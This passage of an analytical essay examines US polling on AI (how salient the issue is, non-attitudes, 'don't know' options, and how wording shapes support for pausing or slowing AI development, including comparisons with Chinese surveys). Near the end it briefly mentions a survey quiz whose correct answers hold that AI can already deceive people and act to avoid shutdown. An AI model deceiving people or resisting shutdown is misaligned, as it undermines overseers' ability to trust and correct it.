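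Age made more difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats. If everyone had answered at random, these groups would have given much the same answers, so at least some people were drawing on an existing attitude, which could have been a view about AI or just a general feeling that America should come first.

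### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues, and 25 percent said extinction was likely but did not list AI.

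By subtraction, roughly 7 percent of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity listed it as a top issue (about 2 percent of all voters), compared with roughly 5 percent of other voters (about 4 percent of all voters). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to list AI.

The most obvious explanation is that many people said "likely" without believing it. The question may have reminded them of a film or a headline, and agreeing had no consequences for them. If so, many of the 27 percent were expressing non-attitudes.

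But a respondent could sincerely give both answers, for example if they expect extinction in a few centuries or think no politician can prevent it. The Associated Press interviewed a truck driver about its September poll. He brought up *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Respondents also had to leave out other issues they care about because they could name only two, so "don't care" in the headline is an overstatement.

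Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared AI to abortion, noting that polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that people might not care about AI until there is a crisis. If they are right, today's rankings poorly predict what voters would care about after an AI disaster, and today's answers about treaties may predict what they would want just as poorly.

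### Does familiarity produce opinions?

If people form opinions on AI as they learn about it, those who know more should answer differently from those who know less. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, offers some evidence. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. They also rated how concerned they would be if China led, and how familiar they were with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars.

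People who felt more familiar with AI gave American leadership higher ratings, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. Their concern about Chinese leadership was at most slightly higher than everyone else's. RAND suggests that the ratings of American leadership reflect enthusiasm for a promising technology, while concern about Chinese leadership reflects a general distrust of China that doesn't depend on knowing about AI.

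That is plausible. If people familiar with AI simply liked to pick high numbers, their concern about China should have risen with familiarity just as much. But RAND interviewed everyone once, so its survey can't show that anybody's view changed as they learned more. People who already wanted America to lead may have been more likely to read about AI. People also rated their own familiarity, and confident people may overrate themselves. RAND doesn't mention adjusting for party or interest in technology, either of which could affect both ratings.

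A higher average among people familiar with AI also does not mean that their opinions are firmer. To show that opinions were forming, RAND would need to find that these people gave steadier answers, or answers more consistent with their other views. On the question about American leadership, 37 percent of all respondents chose 10, 13 percent chose 5 and 6 percent chose 0, while only 7 percent chose 9. Some of the 10s must be firm convictions, but others may not be, because people who want to answer quickly also tend to choose the ends or the middle of a scale.

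RAND's survey didn't require respondents to weigh AI against any other priority, so it doesn't support RAND's conclusion that Americans appear to agree that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority".

### Autumn 2026

By October 2026, company leaders were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one. This gave voters more reason than before to think about AI as a foreign-policy issue, but the polls show little sign that they did. In The Economist/YouGov's October polling, AI had no category of its own among the problems voters named. AP-NORC's 35 percent is also from October, but one reading can't show whether the figure had risen. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities at the end of October.

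The evidence of rising concern about AI is better for domestic issues. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, have also become an election issue. In Gallup's October survey, 30 percent of registered voters called their construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 percent liked such officials.

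Voters who block enough data centres could slow American AI development without thinking about China. Their opposition may be firm, because a data centre affects their electricity bills and the view from their windows. But it does not show that they support an AI treaty, since many may want the data centres built somewhere else.

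## What do "don't know" answers show?

A third of Americans told Pew they were not sure which country was ahead in AI, and some of the others were presumably guessing. People also guess when pollsters ask for opinions. Researchers have measured how often they do this by asking about laws that don't exist.

### Opinions on imaginary laws

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented, should be repealed. According to Smith, 33 percent took a side anyway. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* describes this group as about evenly split.

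Other pollsters have since also asked about fictitious laws. In 1995 the *Washington Post* told people that President Clinton wanted the Public Affairs Act repealed, and 43 percent gave an opinion. Democrats agreed with Clinton and Republicans didn't. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that when YouGov asked the British public about the Act, 18 percent had a view, 9 percent on each side. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes a later test by Bishop with a fictitious Social Security law, on which 22 to 25 percent gave an opinion. The test closest to foreign policy was a HuffPost/YouGov poll on the imaginary Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005. Nearly a quarter of Americans said whether they wanted to repeal it, and 76 percent said they didn't know enough.

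These polls differ in country, decade and method, so the rise from 33 to 43 percent doesn't prove that Clinton's name led more people to answer. But the split between the parties is hard to explain any other way.

The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that almost nobody had heard of, and between 26 and 31 percent offered opinions. One bill was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents apparently inferred from its name that it would curb inflation, and supported it because they wanted lower inflation.

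Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found much the same in Britain. People worked out what the question probably meant, then answered according to their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day. These answers aren't random, contrary to Converse's model. They would fit people's other views, and people would probably repeat them a year later, even if they had guessed wrongly what the law did. Someone who hears of an "AI safety agreement" could reason from its name in the same way.

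Still, most people in each of these polls gave no opinion on the imaginary law. People are probably more tempted to answer questions about AI, because nearly everyone has heard of it and can guess what the questions mean.

### Inviting people to say they don't know

Many polls don't offer "don't know" as an answer, so people have to volunteer it. Smith reports that when Schuman and Presser offered it, the share who chose it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share who couldn't place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative was 4.7 percent when interviewers didn't mention that option and 22.4 percent when they did. Offering the option also significantly reduced the share who gave opinions on obscure or fictitious subjects.

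Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, argued against always offering a no-opinion option. To answer a question well, a person has to interpret it, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. People who are tired or bored may do just enough to give an acceptable answer, which Krosnick calls satisficing. A no-opinion option lets them skip this work, even if they would have found an opinion with a little effort.

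Krosnick had good evidence for this. People say "no opinion" more often late in a questionnaire, when their motivation is fading, and less often when they think a prestigious organisation is running the survey. If offering a "no opinion" option mainly removed random guesses, the remaining answers should be more reliable, but several studies found that they weren't. When researchers pressed people who had said "no opinion" to answer anyway, their answers were valid and predicted other things about them.

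Other evidence fits both explanations. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that a "no opinion" option appealed most to people with the least education. Those people might find the questions more tiring, or might have had less chance to form opinions.

The 2002 article persuaded many pollsters to leave out the "don't know" option, but its data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990. For *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien ran an online experiment in 2022 with 4,810 Americans. The researchers asked all respondents whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including abortion rights, vaccine mandates and the estate tax, and offered a random group a "don't know" option. People who took a side despite having the option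 were more confident in their answers than people who weren't offered it. One respondent, who was asked about the estate tax first with the option and later without it, wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Offering a "don't know" option changed the balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three points. It mattered mainly on low-salience issues and among people who knew little about politics. Krosnick may therefore be right about subjects people know well, where they choose the option mostly to save effort. AI policy is more like the estate tax, so a pollster who leaves out the option probably collects many guesses.

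"Don't know" can also mean "I can't decide". In the 1956 survey that began Converse's panel, interviewers recorded "not sure, it depends" separately from "no opinion". On average, 34 percent of the people who didn't take a side were undecided in this sense, compared with 41 percent in 1960 and 45 percent in a national survey on wind energy. Other people say "don't know" to avoid admitting an unpopular view. A high "don't know" rate on an AI treaty would therefore overstate how many people had no opinion, unless enough others with no opinion had picked a side to offset this.

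### What the Chicago Council's undecided might think

In June 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,022 American adults about AI and quantum computing, a technology that uses quantum physics to do some calculations faster. Respondents could say "I don't know enough to say". Smeltz and El Baz report how many did:

| Question | Don't know enough to say |
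|---|---|
| Are you more excited or more concerned? | 19% |
| Will these technologies affect your own life for better or worse? | 25% |
| Should Congress ban state and local AI laws for ten years? | 29% |
| Is there enough regulation? | 37% |
| Should federal investment go up or down? | 41% |
| Are the benefits worth the risks? | 43% |

Quantum computing accounts for some of these high figures. All of these questions except the one on state and local laws covered both AI and quantum computing, and 79 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with quantum computing, compared with 36 percent for AI. Someone with firm views on AI might reasonably have said they didn't know enough about the pair. But 29 percent said they didn't know enough even on the state and local laws question, which was only about AI.

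Fatigue may account for some of the rest. The pollsters asked about excitement and concern at the start, but asked whether the benefits were worth the risks only after people had rated a long list of both. The share who said they didn't know enough rose from 19 percent on the first question to 43 percent on the second, though the two cover nearly the same subject. If everyone answered both, at least 24 percent of the sample, more than half of the undecided, said how they felt about the technologies and later said they didn't know enough to weigh the benefits against the risks. They may have been tired, or thinking about the details may have made them less sure, but they had some feelings about the subject.

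On that last question, 29 percent said the benefits were worth the risks and 27 percent said they weren't. If every undecided person had sided with the critics, support would have stayed at 29 percent. If they had all sided with the supporters, it would have reached 72 percent:

lowest possible support = share in favour = 29

highest possible support = share in favour + share undecided = 29 + 43 = 72

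The poll's margin of error was plus or minus 3.1 points, so the undecided create far more uncertainty than sampling does. They are unlikely to all choose the same side, but the poll can't show which side would win if everyone had to choose. If the undecided truly have no opinion, support is 29 percent, and the range of possible results shows only how far a campaign could move it.

It is also hard to say how many of the 43 percent had no opinion. Suppose that, as with the imaginary Ukraine law, only 76 percent of people without an opinion admit it. If everyone who chose the option had no opinion, then about 57 percent of all respondents had none (43 divided by 0.76). If half of those who chose it were torn or tired instead, the figure falls to about 28 percent. Both estimates use a rate from a very different question, so they are useful only for showing how much the answer depends on assumptions.

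Answers to the question on regulation were more one-sided. Forty-four percent said there wasn't enough, 11 percent said there was just enough, and 7 percent said there was too much. Of the 62 percent who gave one of these answers, 71 percent (44 ÷ 62) said there wasn't enough. Smeltz and El Baz also cite a 2025 YouGov survey in which 71 percent wanted more regulation of AI, with 41 percent wanting much more and 30 percent somewhat more.

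The Council's undecided respondents might have split like everyone else if the pollsters had pressed them. Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment lends this some support, since leaving out the "don't know" option seldom changed the balance of opinion by much. But if half of the undecided had chosen "not enough" and half had chosen other answers, the total for "not enough" would have been only 62 or 63 percent.

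But the two polls asked different things. YouGov's figure was for AI alone, and its respondents could ask for "somewhat more" regulation, which is a milder position than saying current regulation isn't enough. These differences could easily have cancelled out a real difference between the undecided and the rest. The match also depends on how many of YouGov's respondents took no side. If 10 percent were unsure, then 79 percent (71 ÷ 90) of those who took a side wanted more regulation, and the figures no longer match.

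### Comparing questions within one survey

Some people say "don't know" more readily than others, and some pollsters make that answer easier to give. Comparing questions in the same survey avoids both problems. Puck's July 2026 poll of likely voters asked about Trump's handling of several subjects, with the same answer options for each. It found 22 percent unsure about his handling of AI and 9 percent unsure about his handling of the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) used the same form of question and found 5 percent unsure about his handling of health care, 4 percent about tariffs and 2 percent about border security.

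Many voters evidently don't know what Trump has done about AI, although some of them may have firm views on what he should do. Those who did answer had surprisingly strong opinions. Fourteen percent strongly approved and 38 percent strongly disapproved, together two thirds of those who took a side. On tariffs, a much more familiar subject, the figure was about 72 percent. Much of this strong feeling is probably about Trump, as it was about Clinton when the *Washington Post* asked about a law that didn't exist.

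Few people are unsure when a question makes them choose between two attractive goals. When Gallup asked about keeping AI safety rules even if development slowed, 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. The rules would still have a large majority if everyone who was unsure had chosen speed. But the nearly nine in ten Americans who chose a side had not necessarily thought about the choice before. People can say they favour safety without knowing what the rules are, and they are less inclined to answer "unsure" than "I don't know enough to say".

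Smith (1982), in *Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions*, tested whether people who do answer have real opinions. He used questions about abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment (a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women) because people with real views on one should tend to have matching views on the other. Respondents also said how important the issues were to them, how much information they had, and how likely they were to change their minds.

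The association between views on the two issues was between 0.43 and 0.48 (1 would be perfect) among people who were well informed, unlikely to change their minds, and at least moderately concerned. It averaged about zero among those who fell short on two of these three measures. Oddly, it was 0.22 among people who fell short on all three, which Smith suspected came from chance or a habit of answering questions in a certain way. A weak association can also arise because some people hold unusual but sincere views on both issues, but many people who answered the questions seem to have had little real opinion on them.

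### Who drops out of the percentages

People who say "don't know" tend to have less education, follow the news less and care less about the subject. In Pew's survey on AI, women were also more likely to say "don't know", but men aren't necessarily better informed. When YouGov asked Britons about the Public Affairs Act, which doesn't exist, men were twice as likely as women to offer an opinion.

Similarly, Sturgis and Smith found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on a non-existent issue, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Having just said they followed politics, they may have felt obliged to have a view. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give an opinion on the issue. Opening an AI survey by asking how closely people follow the subject may therefore, by itself, lead more of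 them to offer opinions. Excluding "don't know" answers may also remove some of the more careful respondents.

Leaving the undecided out of the percentages means assuming that they would have split like everyone else. The Chicago Council's question on excitement and concern gives a rough idea of how much error this causes. Among people familiar with AI, 38 percent were more excited, 50 percent were more concerned, and 11 percent didn't know enough. The totals imply that the figures for everyone else were about 13, 53 and 33 percent. People familiar with AI therefore made up 64 percent of the sample but about 70 percent of those who took a side, and within that group they were much less worried than the rest. If the undecided are left out, 64 percent are more concerned than excited. If the undecided in each group had split like the rest of that group, the figure would be 65 percent, so the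 error here is trivial. It could be larger on questions where 40 percent are undecided.

Removing the "don't know" option can cause a different error. Suppose everyone with a degree has an opinion on an AI treaty, but only half of people without degrees do, and 70 percent of those with opinions in each group are in favour. If the remaining people without degrees have to answer, and their random choices split evenly, support in their group falls to 35 + 25, or 60 percent. The poll then shows a ten-point gap between graduates and everyone else, even though support is the same among those with opinions in both groups. Elkjær and Wlezien found substantial effects of this kind on the more demanding questions in their experiment. They warn that researchers who study whether governments listen more to the rich may be mistaking some guesses for disagreement.

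### Treaties

Published no-opinion rates for AI treaties are scarce. The Program for Public Consultation found that majorities of both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. But its respondents read a briefing first, so even a very low "don't know" rate would be weak evidence of how many Americans already had a view.

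A pollster could ask about a treaty on AI development without briefing respondents first, and offer "I don't know enough to say" as an answer. The share choosing it would probably be at least as high as the 29 percent who chose it when asked about the ban on state AI laws, because people would have to judge a foreign government as well as a technology. If 40 percent were in favour, 20 percent were against and 40 percent didn't know enough, a journalist who left out the undecided could report that two thirds of Americans with an opinion wanted the treaty. But its opponents would reach 50 percent if they won over three quarters of the undecided.

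## How much does support for slowing AI depend on the wording?

If people build their answers from whatever the question supplies, pollsters should be able to shift those answers by changing a few words. They had a chance to test this in spring 2023, when they began asking the public whether it agreed with a new open letter on AI. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called on researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it.

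### One pause, three introductions

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It assigned them at random to three versions, which differed only in the introduction:

| Introduction | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" | 61% | 19% |
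| The same, plus critics who think the letter overstates the risks and threatens valuable research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people answered each version, so a difference of up to 7 points between two versions could plausibly be due to chance. YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. It also measured only the net effect, so the letter may have persuaded more people than the totals suggest while putting off others.

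Another weakness is that all respondents had just answered questions about whether AI might cause human extinction, so the phrase "profound risks" added little new information. Even those who got the bare version had just been thinking about extinction.

A few days earlier, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults the version with the letter. Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure. The next poll used exactly the same wording and found 61 percent support, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The first poll was taken soon after the letter, included people who weren't citizens, and didn't mention extinction before asking about the pause. Any of these differences might have mattered, although mentioning extinction should, if anything, have raised support in the second poll. Support varied more between these two polls with the same wording than among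 three wordings in one poll.

### Reducing the pressure to agree

Later that month the research organisation Rethink Priorities rewrote the question, because people may give the answer a pollster seems to want. It replaced "more than 1,000" technology leaders with "some", since a large number suggests that informed people have settled the matter. It also added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". YouGov's third version had also included an opposing view, but from unnamed critics, who may have sounded less authoritative than the letter's signatories.

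Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know. Its researchers thought their more neutral wording might explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. That is plausible, but the samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 respondents from Prolific, an online pool of people paid to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to match the population. The answer options differed too, so some people who would have leaned toward "support" in YouGov's poll may have chosen "neutral" in this one.

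Polls can get quite different results even when their wording is nearly the same. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 percent were in favour. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in the survey that included its pause question, and 70 percent were in favour. That 15-point gap is larger than the gap between Rethink Priorities' pause result and the result for any of YouGov's three versions.

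The researchers warned that the subject was complicated and probably new to most people. They wanted further work to make sure that such questions draw out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions" (another term for non-attitudes). Their data are partly reassuring. People who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction likelier within 50 years were more likely to support a pause, and those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Random answers wouldn't show this pattern. But someone with a vague dislike of AI could have given all these answers without having considered a pause before. By the same survey's estimate, nearly three quarters of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life.

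### Slowing down or stopping

No recent poll repeats YouGov's experiment, but several asked about slowing or stopping AI in 2025 and 2026. The largest is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. The survey company Verasight published *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, and The Daily Beast reported on a poll by Axios and Harris. Quinnipiac University ran a poll with its schools of computing and business. Bryson Gillette also polled 1,000 registered voters in 2026 and published the results under its own name (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

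| What people were asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, "heavily regulated development" of advanced AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Nearly three quarters support |
| "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Just under two thirds support |
| A "temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | Verasight, summer 2025 | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
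| Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or rushing and risking mistakes | Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | 77% to 23% |
| Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and slowing down | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Companies building superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 58% oppose |

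About two thirds of respondents support a pause when it is the only restraint in the question, but only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop AI development when they could also choose to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers the network's own poll from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

These results are compatible. Support for a pause would reach 65 percent if it came from all of the 30 percent who chose "stop" and about three quarters of the 47 percent who chose "slow down", with the latter accepting a pause as the closest available option to what they want. This is only an illustration, because the polls differ in date and sample. But people who answered this way would have real opinions, and their answers would differ because the options did. The gap between 30 and 65 percent is therefore poor evidence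 of non-attitudes. Still, a politician who took the 65 percent as a mandate to stop AI development would be misreading many of the people who said "yes".

A poll question about a bill can also cover several measures at once. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two thirds of likely voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether. Someone who wants the regulator but not the ban has no good way to answer, like the man in the 1950s who wanted private power companies but public housing.

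Leaving out a middle option also raises support for slowing down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. When the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on advanced AI, asked that year about slowing AI down or speeding it up, 72 percent preferred slowing down and 8 percent preferred speeding up. Many people who were content with the pace, or unsure about it, must have leaned toward caution when the question offered two directions. In a more detailed version of the institute's question, support for speeding up rose to 15 percent, while support for slowing down stayed at 72 percent. The extra detail may have given some undecided people a reason to favour speeding up.

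Even polls that ask about the same thing in the same year can get different results for reasons nobody can identify. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 percent said "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", with 16 percent unsure. Ortutay and Sanders report 64, 27 and 8 percent in AP-NORC's September poll, with almost nobody outside those three groups. Yet Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, described another September poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. That poll covered voters and not all adults, and its wording may have differed, but without random assignment nobody can tell how much each possible cause contributed to the 14-point gap with AP-NORC.

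### Conditions that are hard to refuse

Most of the recent questions include a condition such as proof of safety. Few people want to oppose safety, and saying "no" to a pause "until safety is proven" seems like asking for unsafe AI. The conditions also leave the length of the pause unclear. Quinnipiac's option would end the stop once safety "can be evaluated", which might take a few months if the government set up a testing laboratory. Proof of safety might take decades or never come, in which case the pause would amount to a ban. As with the unwritten AI treaties, people who said "yes" may have had very different policies in mind.

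Support is highest when the question mentions little besides a safety requirement. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9 percent opposed it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely voters, the same share wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These figures are probably a fair measure of how many people like safety, but they are weak evidence of how much delay people would accept for it.

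The condition also affects how many people appear to oppose superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The institute released these results with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and reported the two groups together as 64 percent. The total is accurate, but more than half of those people would accept superhuman AI if that condition were met. Bryson Gillette's 2026 question, at least as Mousicos reports it, contained no condition, and 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Most people who would have chosen "only if safe" may have said they were opposed. The word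 "companies" could also have increased opposition, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Measured support for fast or unrestricted AI development depends just as much on the wording. Future of Life Institute (2025) highlighted that only 5 percent supported "fast, unregulated development", but in Bryson Gillette's full report, 16 percent thought that superhuman AI should develop through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. When respondents rated approaches to advanced AI one by one, 39 percent of those who knew least about AI's abilities supported "unrestricted development", as did 52 percent of people who worked in AI.

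### A habit of agreeing

Those last figures are odd because heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in both groups. If 52 percent of AI workers supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, at least 4 percent must have supported both. The true overlap is probably much larger. Agreement bias could explain this, since some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially if they have no view or want to finish the survey quickly.

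Researchers can guard against agreement bias by reversing some of the statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two were in favour of slowing down, for example "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". The third was the same as this example but began "I oppose". The researchers reversed the third score by subtracting it from 8, then averaged all three.

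Suppose that someone with no opinion gives every statement a 6:

average with the reversed statement = (6 + 6 + (8 − 6)) / 3 = 4.7

average without reversing anything = (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 6

A neutral score would be 4, so the reversed statement removes about two thirds of the distortion from people who agree with everything. Equal numbers of statements in each direction would remove all of it. The study's scale for banning advanced AI had three statements in favour of bans and none against, so a person who agreed with everything would look like a firm supporter of bans. Comparing the two scales could therefore make bans look too popular relative to slowing down.

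Asking people to choose between two positions avoids agreement bias, because there is no single statement to agree with. In a January 2024 question described in Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, respondents read that some people want to speed AI up because it will improve lives and make economies richer, while others want to slow it down because of safety risks. Forty-seven percent sided with slowing down, 24 percent with speeding up and 29 percent with neither. Agreement bias may partly explain why support was 20 points higher in Verasight's 2025 question on a temporary pause. But that question also cited "some experts", included no opposing argument, specified that the pause would end and was asked eighteen months later.

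### What people picture when they hear "AI"

A respondent who wants to slow "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot or of a machine that could take over the world. *Appendix C* to the Centre for the Governance of AI's older survey describes an experiment that varied the term. People gave much the same answers when asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management. But nearly everyone can agree that a powerful technology needs careful management, so this question was unlikely to reveal an effect of wording.

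Fuller descriptions of AI may matter more. In January 2023, 9 percent of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities survey that April, 48 percent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might make people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, which could have drawn people out of the middle category. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the same people read descriptions of AI that matches skilled human experts and AI that far exceeds them. Fifty-seven percent thought the first should never be built or should wait until people could confirm it was safe, compared with 64 percent for the second.

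Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* began from two 2025 polls that seemed to contradict each other. When Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, Americans split almost evenly, 42 to 41 percent. When Pew asked about feelings, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 adults, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

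Most respondents had thought of tools like ChatGPT, while others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Only 36 percent mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In that group, 31 percent agreed that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 39 percent disagreed. Among people who had considered only their own lives, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed.

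Second Raven concluded that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews can't show this, because people explained themselves after answering and, like Zaller and Feldman's respondents, may have been defending what they had just said. Second Raven also didn't ask Pew's question, so it didn't test whether the two frames explain the gap between the polls. Among its own respondents, 50 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed, whereas Ipsos had found more than twice as much disagreement with the same wording. A researcher could settle the matter by randomly assigning half of a sample to think about their own lives before answering and the other half to think about society.

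If Second Raven is right, though, support for slowing AI could grow. Someone who judges AI by whether it helps with emails has little reason to want a pause, but might want one after a year of news about layoffs, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict.

### Why Chinese students can't be compared with American adults

Differences in wording are especially easy to overlook when polls come from different countries. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, the two most prestigious in China. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems, 35 percent supported it, and 21 percent were neutral or uncertain. Compared with YouGov's 57 to 61 percent in favour, these results look like a deep disagreement between countries about slowing AI.

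But the American polls covered adults of all ages, while the Chinese respondents were elite students, about 60 percent of them men. In Rethink Priorities' survey, American men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and the oldest Americans were the most supportive. Stanford students might well have answered more like Tsinghua students than like older Americans. The Chinese survey also came a year later and used translations of terms that have no exact equivalent. It was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have made some of them careful on political questions.

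Agreement bias probably doesn't explain the students' opposition, because opposing a pause required them to disagree. They may really be less worried, since 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The survey can't show how much of the difference is between China and America and how much is between students and everyone else.

Corvino and Li also describe a second Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation. It found that 27 percent of respondents would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 6 percent would pause all research on large models. But 91 percent wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. Americans likewise support safety standards almost unanimously, and far fewer choose to stop development. Comparing questions within each country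 is safer than comparing percentages across countries, because each sample is then compared only with itself.

### The part that survives rewording

In all the American polls here that report both sides of a question on slowing or pausing AI, supporters outnumber opponents by roughly two to one or more. The closest results were Rethink Priorities' 51 to 25 percent and Verasight's 47 to 24 percent in 2024, and both questions gave people reasons on each side. Arguments in the question can't fully explain this lean, because YouGov's version contained none and 57 percent still supported a pause, with 22 percent against. The earlier questions about extinction may have raised support, but respondents seem to have already felt some unease about AI.

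Unease about AI doesn't amount to an opinion on any particular policy. Support for restraint is just under half or more than three quarters depending on the question, and the most popular form of restraint also varies between a pause, a slowdown and a safety standard. Uneasy people could say "yes" to all three without having decided how much progress to give up, and some might say "no" if told that China would benefit.

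Bryson Gillette's results suggest that this caution isn't confined to people who know nothing about AI. Among the highest scorers on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent thought superhuman AI should be banned or delayed until it was confirmed safe, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. If support for restraint came mainly from people reacting to pleasant words, the lowest scorers should have been at least as supportive. But the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was "yes", which gave an advantage to people who already feared AI.

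## Does support survive the argument that China would pull ahead?

Politicians who oppose strict limits on AI often argue that such limits would let China overtake the United States. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", among those who have made this argument. If support for restraint came mostly from people who had never thought about China, it should fall sharply once a pollster mentions China.

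### Three articles about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something close to this in 2018, when they surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI. All respondents read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A random quarter read nothing more, and the rest each read one of three short articles.

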